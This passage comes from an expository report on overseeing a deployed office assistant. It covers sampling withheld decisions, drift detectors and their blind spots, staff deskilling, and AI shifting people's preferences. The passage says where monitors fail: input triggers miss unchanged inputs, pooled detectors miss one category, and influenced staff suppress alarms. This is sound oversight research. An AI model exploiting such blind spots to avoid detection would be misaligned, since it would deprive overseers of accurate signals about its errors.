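No one yet knows whether any rule can reach the bound. In Cao's simulations, error rose from 7% to 14% and the acceptable limit was 10%. The extra delay compared with labelling everything was 33 to 39 times 1/b. If the same multiple applied in the running example, the delay would be about 1,000 decisions, still far fewer than 5,900.

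A shorter delay would also change the best withholding rate. If the delay were N + 1/b, the rule would become b = √(pm/k), which gives 0.5%, or ten decisions a day. If it were N + 35/b, the best rate would be about 3%, or 60 a day. The rate needed to keep staff practised is a separate question. These savings depend on people answering quickly. The assistant makes 317 decisions in about 75 minutes of an eight-hour day, but an employee may well leave a hotel booking until the afternoon.

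### Raising the rate as evidence accumulates

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests a more gradual version, which raises the sampling rate as evidence of drift builds up. Li monitors the quality of an AI product's outputs. A cheap AI judge scores every output, and a more expensive AI judge scores a sample, taking the role that people have in the running example. The rate for the next case is

rate = floor + (1 − floor) × (evidence / threshold)

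up to a maximum of 100%. With a floor of 5% and a threshold of 1,000, a tally of 10 gives a rate of 6%, a tally of 100 gives 14.5% and a tally of 500 gives 52.5%. The rate depends only on past evidence, so the false-alarm guarantee remains valid.

In the running example, ignoring chance variation, this formula would shorten the delay from about 5,900 decisions to about 3,400. The improvement is limited because the tally grows by multiplication. It takes two-thirds of the 297 answers to reach 100, and staff give most of those while the rate is below 10%. A steeper formula would raise the rate sooner, but it would also raise it more often in response to chance runs of disagreement.

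In Li's tests with artificial drift, escalation cost 21–28% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that. A fixed sample of 30% cost 43% and still missed the drift in 28% of runs. But escalation took longer to detect drift, and on the faintest drift it did no better than a fixed rate with the same budget. Escalation is therefore mainly a way to save money when drift is rare and fairly obvious.

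### Triggers based on inputs

The organisation can also look for changes in the assistant's requests, which it can do without human answers, and ask people for more answers when it finds one. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes an early system of this kind. A first test looks for change without using labels. If it finds any, the system requests labels for cases from before and after the suspected change and uses them in a second test to confirm or reject the change. If the second test rejects it, the system starts monitoring again.

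Cao's version compares the average input in each block of cases with its usual value. If a block looks unusual, people label every case in the next one. The alarm still depends only on the labels, so a harmless change in the inputs can't set it off by itself. Cao proves, for a simple statistical model, that this trigger removes the wait of 1/b when a harmful change also shifts the inputs. In tests with American census data, the fastest of three rules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's to detect harmful changes of this kind.

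The trigger can request a very large number of labels after a harmless change. One test used a model trained on Californian data to predict incomes. The inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The trigger could not distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one in advance, and it requested more than 99.7% of the labels in Washington. Cao's theory limits only the labels requested before the inputs change, so these requests did not exceed its limit.

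The same thing could happen when the foreign office opens. The trigger would detect the unfamiliar requests on the first day and might return all 2,000 daily decisions to the staff, even if the assistant was handling them well. Capping withheld decisions at, say, 400 a day would prevent this, but it would also delay the alarm if the change turned out to be harmful.

The new parent poses the opposite problem, because their requests stay the same and so don't set off the trigger. In a task about travel times, Cao changed the right answers but not the inputs. With a label budget of 0.2% and a limit of 200,000 cases, the input trigger missed the change in all 500 runs, a rule based on past labels missed it in two, and a hybrid that split its budget between the two methods missed it in 49. Cao also proves that when a change leaves the inputs as they were, the lower bound applies to every sampling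 rule, including those that use the inputs. An organisation that uses an input trigger should therefore reserve some of its budget for continuous random sampling.

### Predictions in place of human answers

Another way to save human answers is to have a second model predict them. The organisation can't simply trust the predictions, but it can use the withheld decisions to correct them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this by extending Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful changes. In the terms of the running example, their estimate is

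disagreement rate = η × (average predicted disagreement on the assistant's cases) + average of (actual − η × predicted disagreement) on withheld cases

where η sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose η is 1 and the second model predicts disagreement on 10% of the 1,900 cases that the assistant decides itself. On the 100 withheld cases, it predicts 12 disagreements and the staff record 16. The raw rate is 16%, but the combined estimate is 10% + (16% − 12%) = 14%. The predictions suggest that the draw happened to pick some difficult cases that day.

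This correction keeps the estimate right on average however bad the predictions are, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on their quality, but the reduction in human answers needed does. With the best choice of η and many predicted cases, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between actual and predicted disagreement from case to case. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of human answers needed by about 9%, and halving it would take a correlation above 0.7. A running alarm gains somewhat less, because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range requires a more conservative detector. With weak predictions, the effect of the wider range can outweigh the benefit of the lower variance.

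Using predictions produced modest gains in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task, the error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with predictions and step 800 without them. In a question-answering task, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and step 530 without them. Better predictions, from GPT-4.1 as the second model, brought the average alarm in that task forward to about step 450, a delay about a third shorter than without predictions.

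An organisation may hope to avoid the cost of a second model by having the assistant predict the employee's choice. But the assistant's prediction of that choice is its own committed choice, so the predicted disagreement is zero in every case. With zeros in place of the predictions, the formula becomes

η × 0 + average of (actual disagreement − η × 0) = average actual disagreement

which is exactly what the organisation would have calculated without any predictions.

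Drift can be detected slightly sooner if the monitored model reports its confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a measure that penalised high-confidence errors more than low-confidence ones, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. Confidence helps because it varies from case to case and is related to the errors, but that relationship may not last when preferences change. For example, the assistant will be as confident as before when it chooses a cheap flight for the new parent.

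In tests based on 12 behavioural studies, Wang and colleagues found that digital twins, the models that answer as a particular person would, did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. The twins draw on so much information about each person that they seem better suited to the task, but they fell short because they are weak at telling individuals apart. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average the same but remove all information about individuals. Human answers can correct an average that is too high or too low, but they can't supply the information about individuals that the predictions lack.

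Wang and colleagues then tried a study of how Americans think the opposing political party sees them, which should have been easier because the participants' own party was directly relevant. They varied both the models and the information the models received. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. A twin has a further weakness for detecting drift because it is itself a preference model built from old answers, so it may go on predicting that the new parent wants the cheapest flight.

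### Whether to favour uncertain decisions

It seems wasteful to withhold decisions that the assistant almost certainly got right. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed asking for labels more often where a model is uncertain and weighting the results to avoid bias. In theory, the best probability of asking is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of case. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès blend an estimate of it with a constant rate.

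In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) varied the blend. In a survey about approval of two politicians, a constant rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the half-and-half blend that Zrnic and Candès had used. Results were similar for politeness ratings, wine ratings and a synthetic dataset. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a good learning method settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows if it sets the rate from past data without looking at the current case.

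This proof doesn't cover methods that use the uncertainty of the current case. Li cites it as showing that sampling by uncertainty is no better than a fixed budget in the long run, which is more than the theorem proves. Sfyraki and Wang tested such methods in experiments, and a method with better estimates of uncertainty might still do better.

In the running example, even perfect estimates would hardly help. Counting the staff's slips, the disagreement rates are 21.2% on uncertain decisions and 13.2% on confident ones. With the weighted estimate described earlier, the best withholding rates are proportional to the square roots of these figures, so the organisation should withhold uncertain decisions only 1.27 times as often as confident ones. That would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1% compared with equal rates. If the staff never slipped, the ideal ratio would be 1.87,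 and the variance would fall by about 5%. The organisation can therefore withhold both kinds of decision at the same rate unless it has another reason to look at uncertain cases.

Random selection may also be better for repairing a model after it has drifted. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that identifies household devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. The data were 3.8 million traffic records from 21 types of device, collected over more than two years. Retraining on cases chosen at random worked better than retraining on cases chosen by a drift detector, because the detector picked out only some of the new behaviour. The detector was more useful for deciding how many cases to label, so Azizi and colleagues recommend labelling more traffic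 when behaviour is changing quickly and choosing it at random. An organisation could likewise use a drift detector to decide how many decisions to withhold, and choose which ones at random.

### Separate detectors for categories and people

A single monitor for all decisions can miss a problem in one category. Li divided a product's outputs by topic and made quality drop slightly in one of them, on a criterion where the cheap judge could not detect the drop. A single monitor for all topics never detected it, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budgets.

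Suppose hotel bookings make up 5% of the assistant's decisions, and disagreement on them rises from 14% to 40%. Overall disagreement then rises only to 15.3%, so a pooled CUSUM set to detect a rise to 22% will probably never raise an alarm. A detector for hotels alone needs 34 withheld bookings, or seven working days at five a day. If the organisation runs 20 such detectors, it should raise the threshold by a factor of 20 to control the total number of false alarms, as Li does. The hotel detector then needs 49 bookings, or ten working days. Withholding 20% of hotel bookings instead of 5% would cut this to two and a half days, but people would have to make 15 more decisions a day.

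An organisation can divide its withheld decisions into too many groups. Fifty employees and ten categories make 500 combinations, each of which would get one withheld decision a week on average. With a threshold 500 times as high, a jump to 40% in one combination would take 64 withheld decisions to detect, or well over a working year.

The same trade-off applies to individuals such as the new parent. The organisation can run both kinds of detector and average them, giving half the weight to the pooled detector and splitting the other half equally among 50 personal ones. The pooled detector would then need about 30 more withheld decisions to detect a rise to 22%, for a total of 327. The new parent's detector would need about 57 instead of 34, which takes 28 working days at two a day.

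By the square-root rule, monitoring individuals seems to justify withholding more than 5% of decisions. Suppose each employee's preferences change sharply about once in a working year, or 10,000 decisions. When disagreement rises from 14% to 40%, model error rises from 5% to 37.5%, so m is about 1.6 if one error is still counted as equal to five human decisions. With N at 57, the best rate is about 10%, or four decisions a day per person, and the alarm would come roughly 14 working days after the change. Fewer decisions would be enough for employees whose circumstances seldom change. An organisation could also ask people to report big changes in their lives, which takes less effort than running any detector, though some people will forget or prefer not to say.

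### Decisions too costly to withhold

The time a human decision takes varies by category. Choosing a hotel may take ten minutes and answering an invitation two. According to the rule, a fivefold rise in k lowers the best withholding rate by a factor of √5, from 8.6% to 3.9%. But a bad hotel also causes more trouble than a clumsy reply. If errors also do five times as much harm, the two changes cancel out and the best rate stays at 8.6%. The organisation should therefore consider the ratio of decision time to the harm an error does, and not exempt a category just because its decisions take a long time.

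Withholding some decisions may do too much harm, however few are withheld. If an airline cancels a flight and the last seats on the next one are selling fast, waiting for a traveller to get out of a meeting could leave them at the airport overnight. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe the medical equivalent as an infinite k₁, where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. A holdout set is then impossible, and they conclude that the organisation must accept a score well short of the best possible one. They see less difficulty where a missing score does little harm, as with tooth decay.

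Unlike their method, monitoring needs the person's choice but doesn't need anyone to carry it out. So the assistant can book the seat at once, and the software can later show the traveller the flights that were available and ask which they would have taken. Their answer is weaker evidence than a real unaided decision, because the traveller has nothing at stake and may have already seen the booking, and people tend to remember options differently once they know how things turned out. The organisation should record these answers separately and compare them only with one another.

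The disagreement rate doesn't cover categories of decision where even a delayed question is impossible. If emergency rebookings are one such category, making up 3% of decisions, and the assistant's error rate on them triples, the log of withheld decisions won't show it. The organisation should therefore list the exempt categories in advance, because managers who can exempt cases one at a time will probably exempt the awkward ones.

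## Loss of human skill when most decisions are delegated

The square-root rule assumes that people decide equally well no matter how rarely they do it. At a withholding rate of 5%, each employee makes two unaided decisions a day and the assistant makes the other 38. This lack of practice can cause deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task well unaided. Someone who used to book every trip may forget which fares allow changes. They may also start to treat the occasional booking as a nuisance.

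Deskilling would make the check less sensitive, because slips hide part of any rise in model error. If the staff's slip rate doubled from 10% to 20%, CUSUM would need about 720 withheld decisions instead of 297 to detect a tripling of model error, even after the organisation had corrected the baseline. Under the square-root rule, the best withholding rate would then rise from 8.6% to 13.4%.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

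The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot adenomas at the end of 2021. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, was 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months after, it was 22.4% in examinations done without AI. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall.

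According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so doctors could not save it for their hardest patients. But the comparison between the periods before and after the AI arrived was observational, and other things may have changed. The patients' age and sex do not explain the fall, because the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.73 times their earlier level in the raw figures and to 0.69 times after adjustment for both. Workload is harder to rule out, because it rose after the AI arrived, and a hurried doctor may find fewer adenomas with the same skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also point out that the study cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort.

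According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that clinicians who use AI continuously may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes a loss of care at least as much as a loss of ability. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, called for more studies to confirm the effect.

These doctors were still doing a random share of their examinations unaided, much as the office staff would. If lack of practice caused the fall, that share was not enough to prevent it. But three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they are still using, so a change in habits or effort seems at least as likely.

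### Experiments in which people lose AI help

Randomised experiments can show whether AI causes a decline in skill, but most so far have measured this only over minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 American participants in total. In each, one group worked on a series of problems with a chatbot that would give the answer on request, then on three more without it. The other group worked without AI throughout. Participants in both groups could skip problems.

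| Task | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by asking it for the answers. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

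How people used the chatbot seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference. An assistant that books a hotel on its own is more like a chatbot that gives answers than one that gives hints.

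The whole session took about 15 minutes, participants began the final problems immediately after losing the chatbot, and they earned the same whether or not they answered correctly. The results therefore show how people react to losing help, but not whether the effect would grow over months of use or fade by the next morning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning on the job. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, and the AI users were not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference in scores to the errors that people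 without AI had to find and fix themselves.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users into six patterns. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or tried to understand the code, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. These averages are rough because the six patterns cover only 26 people. The experiment was about skills people did not yet have, so it applies more directly to a new employee who has never booked a business trip than to one who has booked hundreds.

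Some studies find no harm to skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), children and teenagers learned to program with or without an AI that wrote code. According to a later review, *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), the AI helped learners aged 10 to 17 complete tasks and retain what they had learned, and did not harm their later work without it. Some learners asked for code one small step at a time, which let them study each piece. Shen and Tamkin also cite an experiment on writing tasks such as a welcoming email, the closest of these to an assistant's replies. Participants wrote better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they went back to writing alone, which is a milder result than a loss of skill.

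### Pilots and the skills that fade first

Aviation has used automation for much longer. Gan and Gan review several studies of airline pilots. In one, a simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. A 1998 review of research on skill retention likewise found that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones when people stop using them. Another study that Gan and Gan review, of 126 randomly selected pilots, found that recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

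Choosing a flight or answering a complaint is cognitive work, so on this evidence the skills involved are among those more vulnerable to loss. The importance of recent practice also suggests that years of booking trips before the assistant arrived may protect an employee less than one would hope. But the tasks studied all have right answers, such as whether an adenoma is present or whether an aircraft is on the correct approach path, while a choice between two hotels does not.

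### What deskilling could mean for preferences

A person who rarely makes a certain kind of decision may begin to weigh fewer factors. An employee who once compared hotels by price, noise, location and cancellation terms may come to look only at price. Repeating old cases would not reveal this, and might even suggest an improvement, because Keswani and colleagues found that people who weighed fewer facts contradicted themselves less. An employee who always picks the cheapest hotel is consistent, even if they would choose a different one after a minute's thought.

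The employee's knowledge of the options can also fade. They may not know that the hotel by the station has changed hands, or that a regular client now prefers phone calls, because the assistant has handled both for a year. The nearest parallel is Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which measured what people had learned about a tool while AI did part of the work. The organisation can make up for some of this loss by showing the relevant facts with the options.

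A loss of care would be harder to repair. If 38 decisions a day require no effort, the other two may feel like an interruption, and the employee may take the first acceptable option. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so working without it feels harder than it used to. The increase in skipped problems in two of their three experiments fits this explanation, as does the suggestion that the Polish doctors became less motivated.

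Delegation probably causes less deskilling here than in medicine or programming. The new parent does not need practice at booking flights to know that they want to be home by evening. People still choose hotels for their own holidays, and when the assistant books one for work, they stay there and find out whether they like it. Delegating replies can reduce skill more, because an employee who no longer reads a client's emails loses the knowledge needed to reply well.

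These studies make it plausible that people become somewhat less careful and less knowledgeable when they delegate decisions. They can't be used to estimate the size of this loss, because none of them measured purchases, bookings or other choices that depend on taste. They give even less reason to think that people forget what matters to them.

### A model of practice and decay

How much practice is enough depends on how fast skill fades. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe skill as a number between 0 and 1 that rises when people do a task themselves and falls when they delegate it. With a fixed withholding rate b, their equation becomes

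rate of change of skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [b(1 − skill) − D(1 − b) × skill]

The first term in the square brackets is learning from the decisions people make themselves, which slows as they approach perfect skill. The second is decay from the decisions they delegate, and D is the strength of that decay relative to learning. The factors in front keep skill between 0 and 1. Skill stops changing when learning and decay balance, which happens at

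skill = b / (b + D(1 − b))

| Withholding rate | Skill if D = 2 | Skill if D = 0.1 | Skill if D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 8.6% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

At a withholding rate of 5%, staff could keep most of their skill or almost none, depending on D. To keep skill at 0.9, they would have to make about 8% of decisions themselves if D is 0.01, 47% if D is 0.1, and 95% if D is 2. Huang and Vishnoi use 2 as the default in their figures, but they chose it for illustration and did not estimate it from data. They present the model as a description of how skill and reliance can interact, not as a calibrated forecast.

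Some of the model's assumptions fit preference decisions poorly. In the model, people learn because an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, tells them how well they did. An employee who picks a hotel learns whether it was pleasant, but not whether another of the 60 would have suited them better. If poor feedback halved how much people learn from each decision, the effect would be the same as doubling D, and a skill of 0.34 would fall to 0.21. Huang and Vishnoi consider a variant in which people learn from the AI's work. If that learning is as strong as the decay and the AI's skill is 0.9, people who delegate everything settle at a skill of 0.45 instead of 0. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) raises a similar possibility for doctors who use AI to diagnose cancer.

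The formula also depends on the share of decisions people make, not their number. Under the formula, an employee who makes two out of 40 decisions a day ends up with far less skill than one who makes two out of four, although both get the same practice. That may be right if delegating 36 more decisions a day weakens a person's habits, but it is doubtful for knowledge that fades with time.

Most of Huang and Vishnoi's paper concerns people who can choose how much to delegate. If the AI does better than they do, they rely on it more, their skill falls, and the AI then looks better still. If two people start with slightly different skill or reliance, one can end up highly skilled and working alone while the other delegates everything. A more capable AI moves more people towards full delegation. A random draw interrupts this cycle by taking the choice to delegate the withheld 5% of cases away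 from staff, provided that they do not hand those cases back to the AI.

### Is keeping people sharp a weak requirement?

Christiano thought keeping people sharp was a very weak requirement that even a tiny probability of consultation could meet. At the 0.001% probability in Christiano's example, the organisation would consult each employee about once in ten working years. At that rate, skill would stay at 0.9 in Huang and Vishnoi's model only if D were about one in a million. The model may be wrong, but one decision in ten years is too few to count as practice.

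The view is easier to defend for a system that makes far more decisions. If a trading system makes ten million decisions a day, 0.001% of them is 100, enough to keep a small team busy. The view is also more plausible where people stay in practice by other means, or where the decision mainly requires them to know what they value. The studies of pilots and of people who lost AI help count against it for an office whose staff must also know the options and make the effort to compare them.

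### Better automation and weaker reserves

An organisation may let skills decline for sensible reasons. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisation bears the full cost of missed errors, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses how much practice to pay for. A better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice.

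| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, staff end up barely better than people without specific training, who would detect about 13% of errors. They make up most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining them at once. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the one with the worst (15.0%). These results are simulated and depend on the checker being a substitute for human skill. If a good checker instead made expert judgment more useful, the organisation might give its staff more practice.

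Retraining cannot improve decisions people make before it takes effect. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, so they need to start 37% above the required level to stay above it in the meantime (1/0.9³ = 1.372).

Rules for setting the withholding rate can have the same effect as a better checker. If drift begins only once a year, the square-root rule gives a rate of 1.7%. At that rate, skill settles at 0.63 by Huang and Vishnoi's formula if D is 0.01, and at 0.15 if D is 0.1. Sampling on demand, as Cao proposes, could lower the routine rate to 0.5%, or one decision per employee per week. After a harmful change, the alarm would then depend on about 300 answers in quick succession from people who had hardly made such decisions for months. In drift monitoring, a loss of skill also delays the discovery that the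 checker has failed, because the organisation relies on the staff's decisions to find out. Gan and Gan assume instead that the organisation recognises the failure at once.

Commercial incentives may not spread practice evenly either. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in a task that AI usually does better. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to gain and the firm needs them when the AI fails. If workers can move to another employer, the firm may favour the more skilled, since they value jobs that build their skills. Involvement can also peak when the AI is moderately reliable, because the firm has no reason to maintain a fallback for a system that never fails and little reason to use a system that fails often. A random draw with equal rates gives everyone the same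 share of practice, regardless of how much the firm would gain from each worker's involvement.

### Giving people practice on purpose

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that a system for distributing work could occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, accepting a small loss of efficiency to maintain their skills. It also proposes having experts write down the reasons for their judgments. For junior staff, it proposes a system that tracks each person's progress, picks tasks at the edge of their ability, and gradually withdraws the AI's help. The paper does not test these ideas.

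Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise recommend that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity during essay writing. This evidence is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the losses persist after years of use.

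Safety-critical professions have long had rules about practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to fly passengers. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a practical test every year.

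Encouraging manual practice without recording it worked less well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did. Withheld decisions avoid this problem because the log already records who decided what and when.

At a rate of 5%, each employee makes about 125 unaided decisions a quarter. If hotel bookings make up 5% of the total, only about six of those decisions are hotel bookings. That is twice the pilots' minimum for landings, though nobody knows whether the two skills fade at similar speeds. The number of decisions is also a poor measure of their quality, which is why reactor operators have to take a test. Gan and Gan recommend combining a minimum amount of unaided checking with regular tests on cases with known answers. For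 hotel bookings, these tests could cover facts such as cancellation terms, but not preferences.

### One rate for measurement and practice

If skill fades slowly, a single withholding rate can both measure drift and maintain skill. With D at 0.01, the 8.6% rate recommended by the square-root rule also keeps skill at 0.90. With D at 0.1, keeping skill at that level would require people to make nearly half of all decisions, which would defeat the point of having an assistant.

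Measurement requires a random draw of cases, whereas people learn most from cases suited to their level. The organisation can pool employees' answers to measure shared changes, but each employee has to practise making bookings to maintain their own skill. Seeing the assistant's choice afterwards may help someone who is practising, but it could influence their next unaided decision.

An organisation can sensibly keep a constant random sample for measurement and add practice cases for people and categories that the sample rarely reaches. It should log the added cases separately and exclude them from the disagreement rate. It should also be reluctant to cut the routine sampling rate to almost nothing, even if a clever sampling rule would allow it.

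To find out how quickly its staff lose skill, the organisation could randomly assign half of them to a withholding rate of 5% and half to 20%, then test both groups after six months with repeated old cases and questions about the options. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the two groups would eventually settle at 0.84 and 0.96 if D is 0.01, but at 0.34 and 0.71 if it is 0.1. If the slip rate were 15% in one group and 10% in the other, the organisation would need about 470 repeated cases per group, or 19 per employee, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Until it has a result, it can protect the rarer skills with little extra work. Doubling each employee's unaided hotel bookings from six a quarter to twelve would take an extra hour a quarter, at ten minutes a booking.

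## How an AI changes the preferences it is checked against

Practice can keep an employee good at booking hotels, but the assistant may still change which hotels they like. Suppose it has booked rooms in the same chain for a year. When the software leaves the Lisbon booking to the employee, they see all 60 hotels with no recommendation and pick one from that chain. The decision meets the procedure's rules for being unaided, but the assistant's earlier bookings influenced it.

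This kind of influence lowers the disagreement rate. After the foreign office opens, model error is 8% and disagreement is 16.4%. If staff come to prefer the assistant's choice in half the cases where it was wrong, model error falls to 4% and disagreement to 13.2%. That is below the original 14%, so the alarm will probably never go off. Model error falls because the staff's preferences have moved toward the assistant's choices, even though the assistant is no better at predicting their original preferences.

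The organisation could run a second detector that looks for falls in disagreement. If model error dropped from 5% to 2%, disagreement would drop from 14% to 11.6%, and a CUSUM tuned to that change would take about 2,700 withheld decisions, or 27 working days, to signal it. But successful retraining also lowers disagreement, so the organisation would still have to find out whether the model had moved towards the staff or the staff towards the model.

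### Influence on answers people give first

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a procedure much like a series of withheld decisions. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, and at baseline participants called 49.9% of all groups sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI called about 65% of groups sad. In the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, participants called 50.7% of groups sad in the first 50 trials and 61.4% in the last 50.

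People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. Those answers were less biased than the AI's, but what participants were told about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants answered "sad" in only 55.3% of the last 50 trials.

The AI got its bias from the 5,000 human answers it was trained on. Of these, 53% were "sad", and the AI exaggerated this slight lean because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every group sad. A preference model can exaggerate in a similar way. If the traveller takes the morning flight 73 times in 100, an assistant that always books the higher-scoring option will book it every time. If the traveller gets used to morning flights, their later choices will show a stronger preference for them than the choices used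 to train the model.

People's judgments can also improve when they move towards an AI's. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points on average, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. The researchers did not test how long either effect lasted.

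### What remains when the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from tissue images by judging which of two colours covered more of the sample. For 60 images, some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was always wrong on one type of sample and right on the rest. These participants then classified 25 images without the AI and kept making the same errors, even though the rule was simple and they had practised it beforehand.

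In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), the same researchers found that people picked up less of the AI's bias when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

Unlike these tasks, preferences often have no right answer, so experiments on opinions are a closer comparison. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users'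 Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Scientific American reports that warnings did not reduce the effect in this case, whether people received them before or after writing. This may be because a warned participant can check a tissue sample against a rule but has no such rule for an opinion. Participants also tended not to notice that their views had changed. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) found the same in interviews with 19 people who had written with AI. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, even though much of their effort had gone into judging the AI's suggestions instead of forming their own ideas.

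Studies that run for weeks are closer to office use than a survey taken right after a writing task, which can't show whether a new opinion lasts. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. Those students had more creative ideas while they had ChatGPT, but lost this advantage when it was taken away. Their ideas also became more alike, and were still more alike 30 days after the experiment. If an assistant has the same effect on tastes, a model that serves the typical employee well will appear to improve as employees' tastes become more alike.

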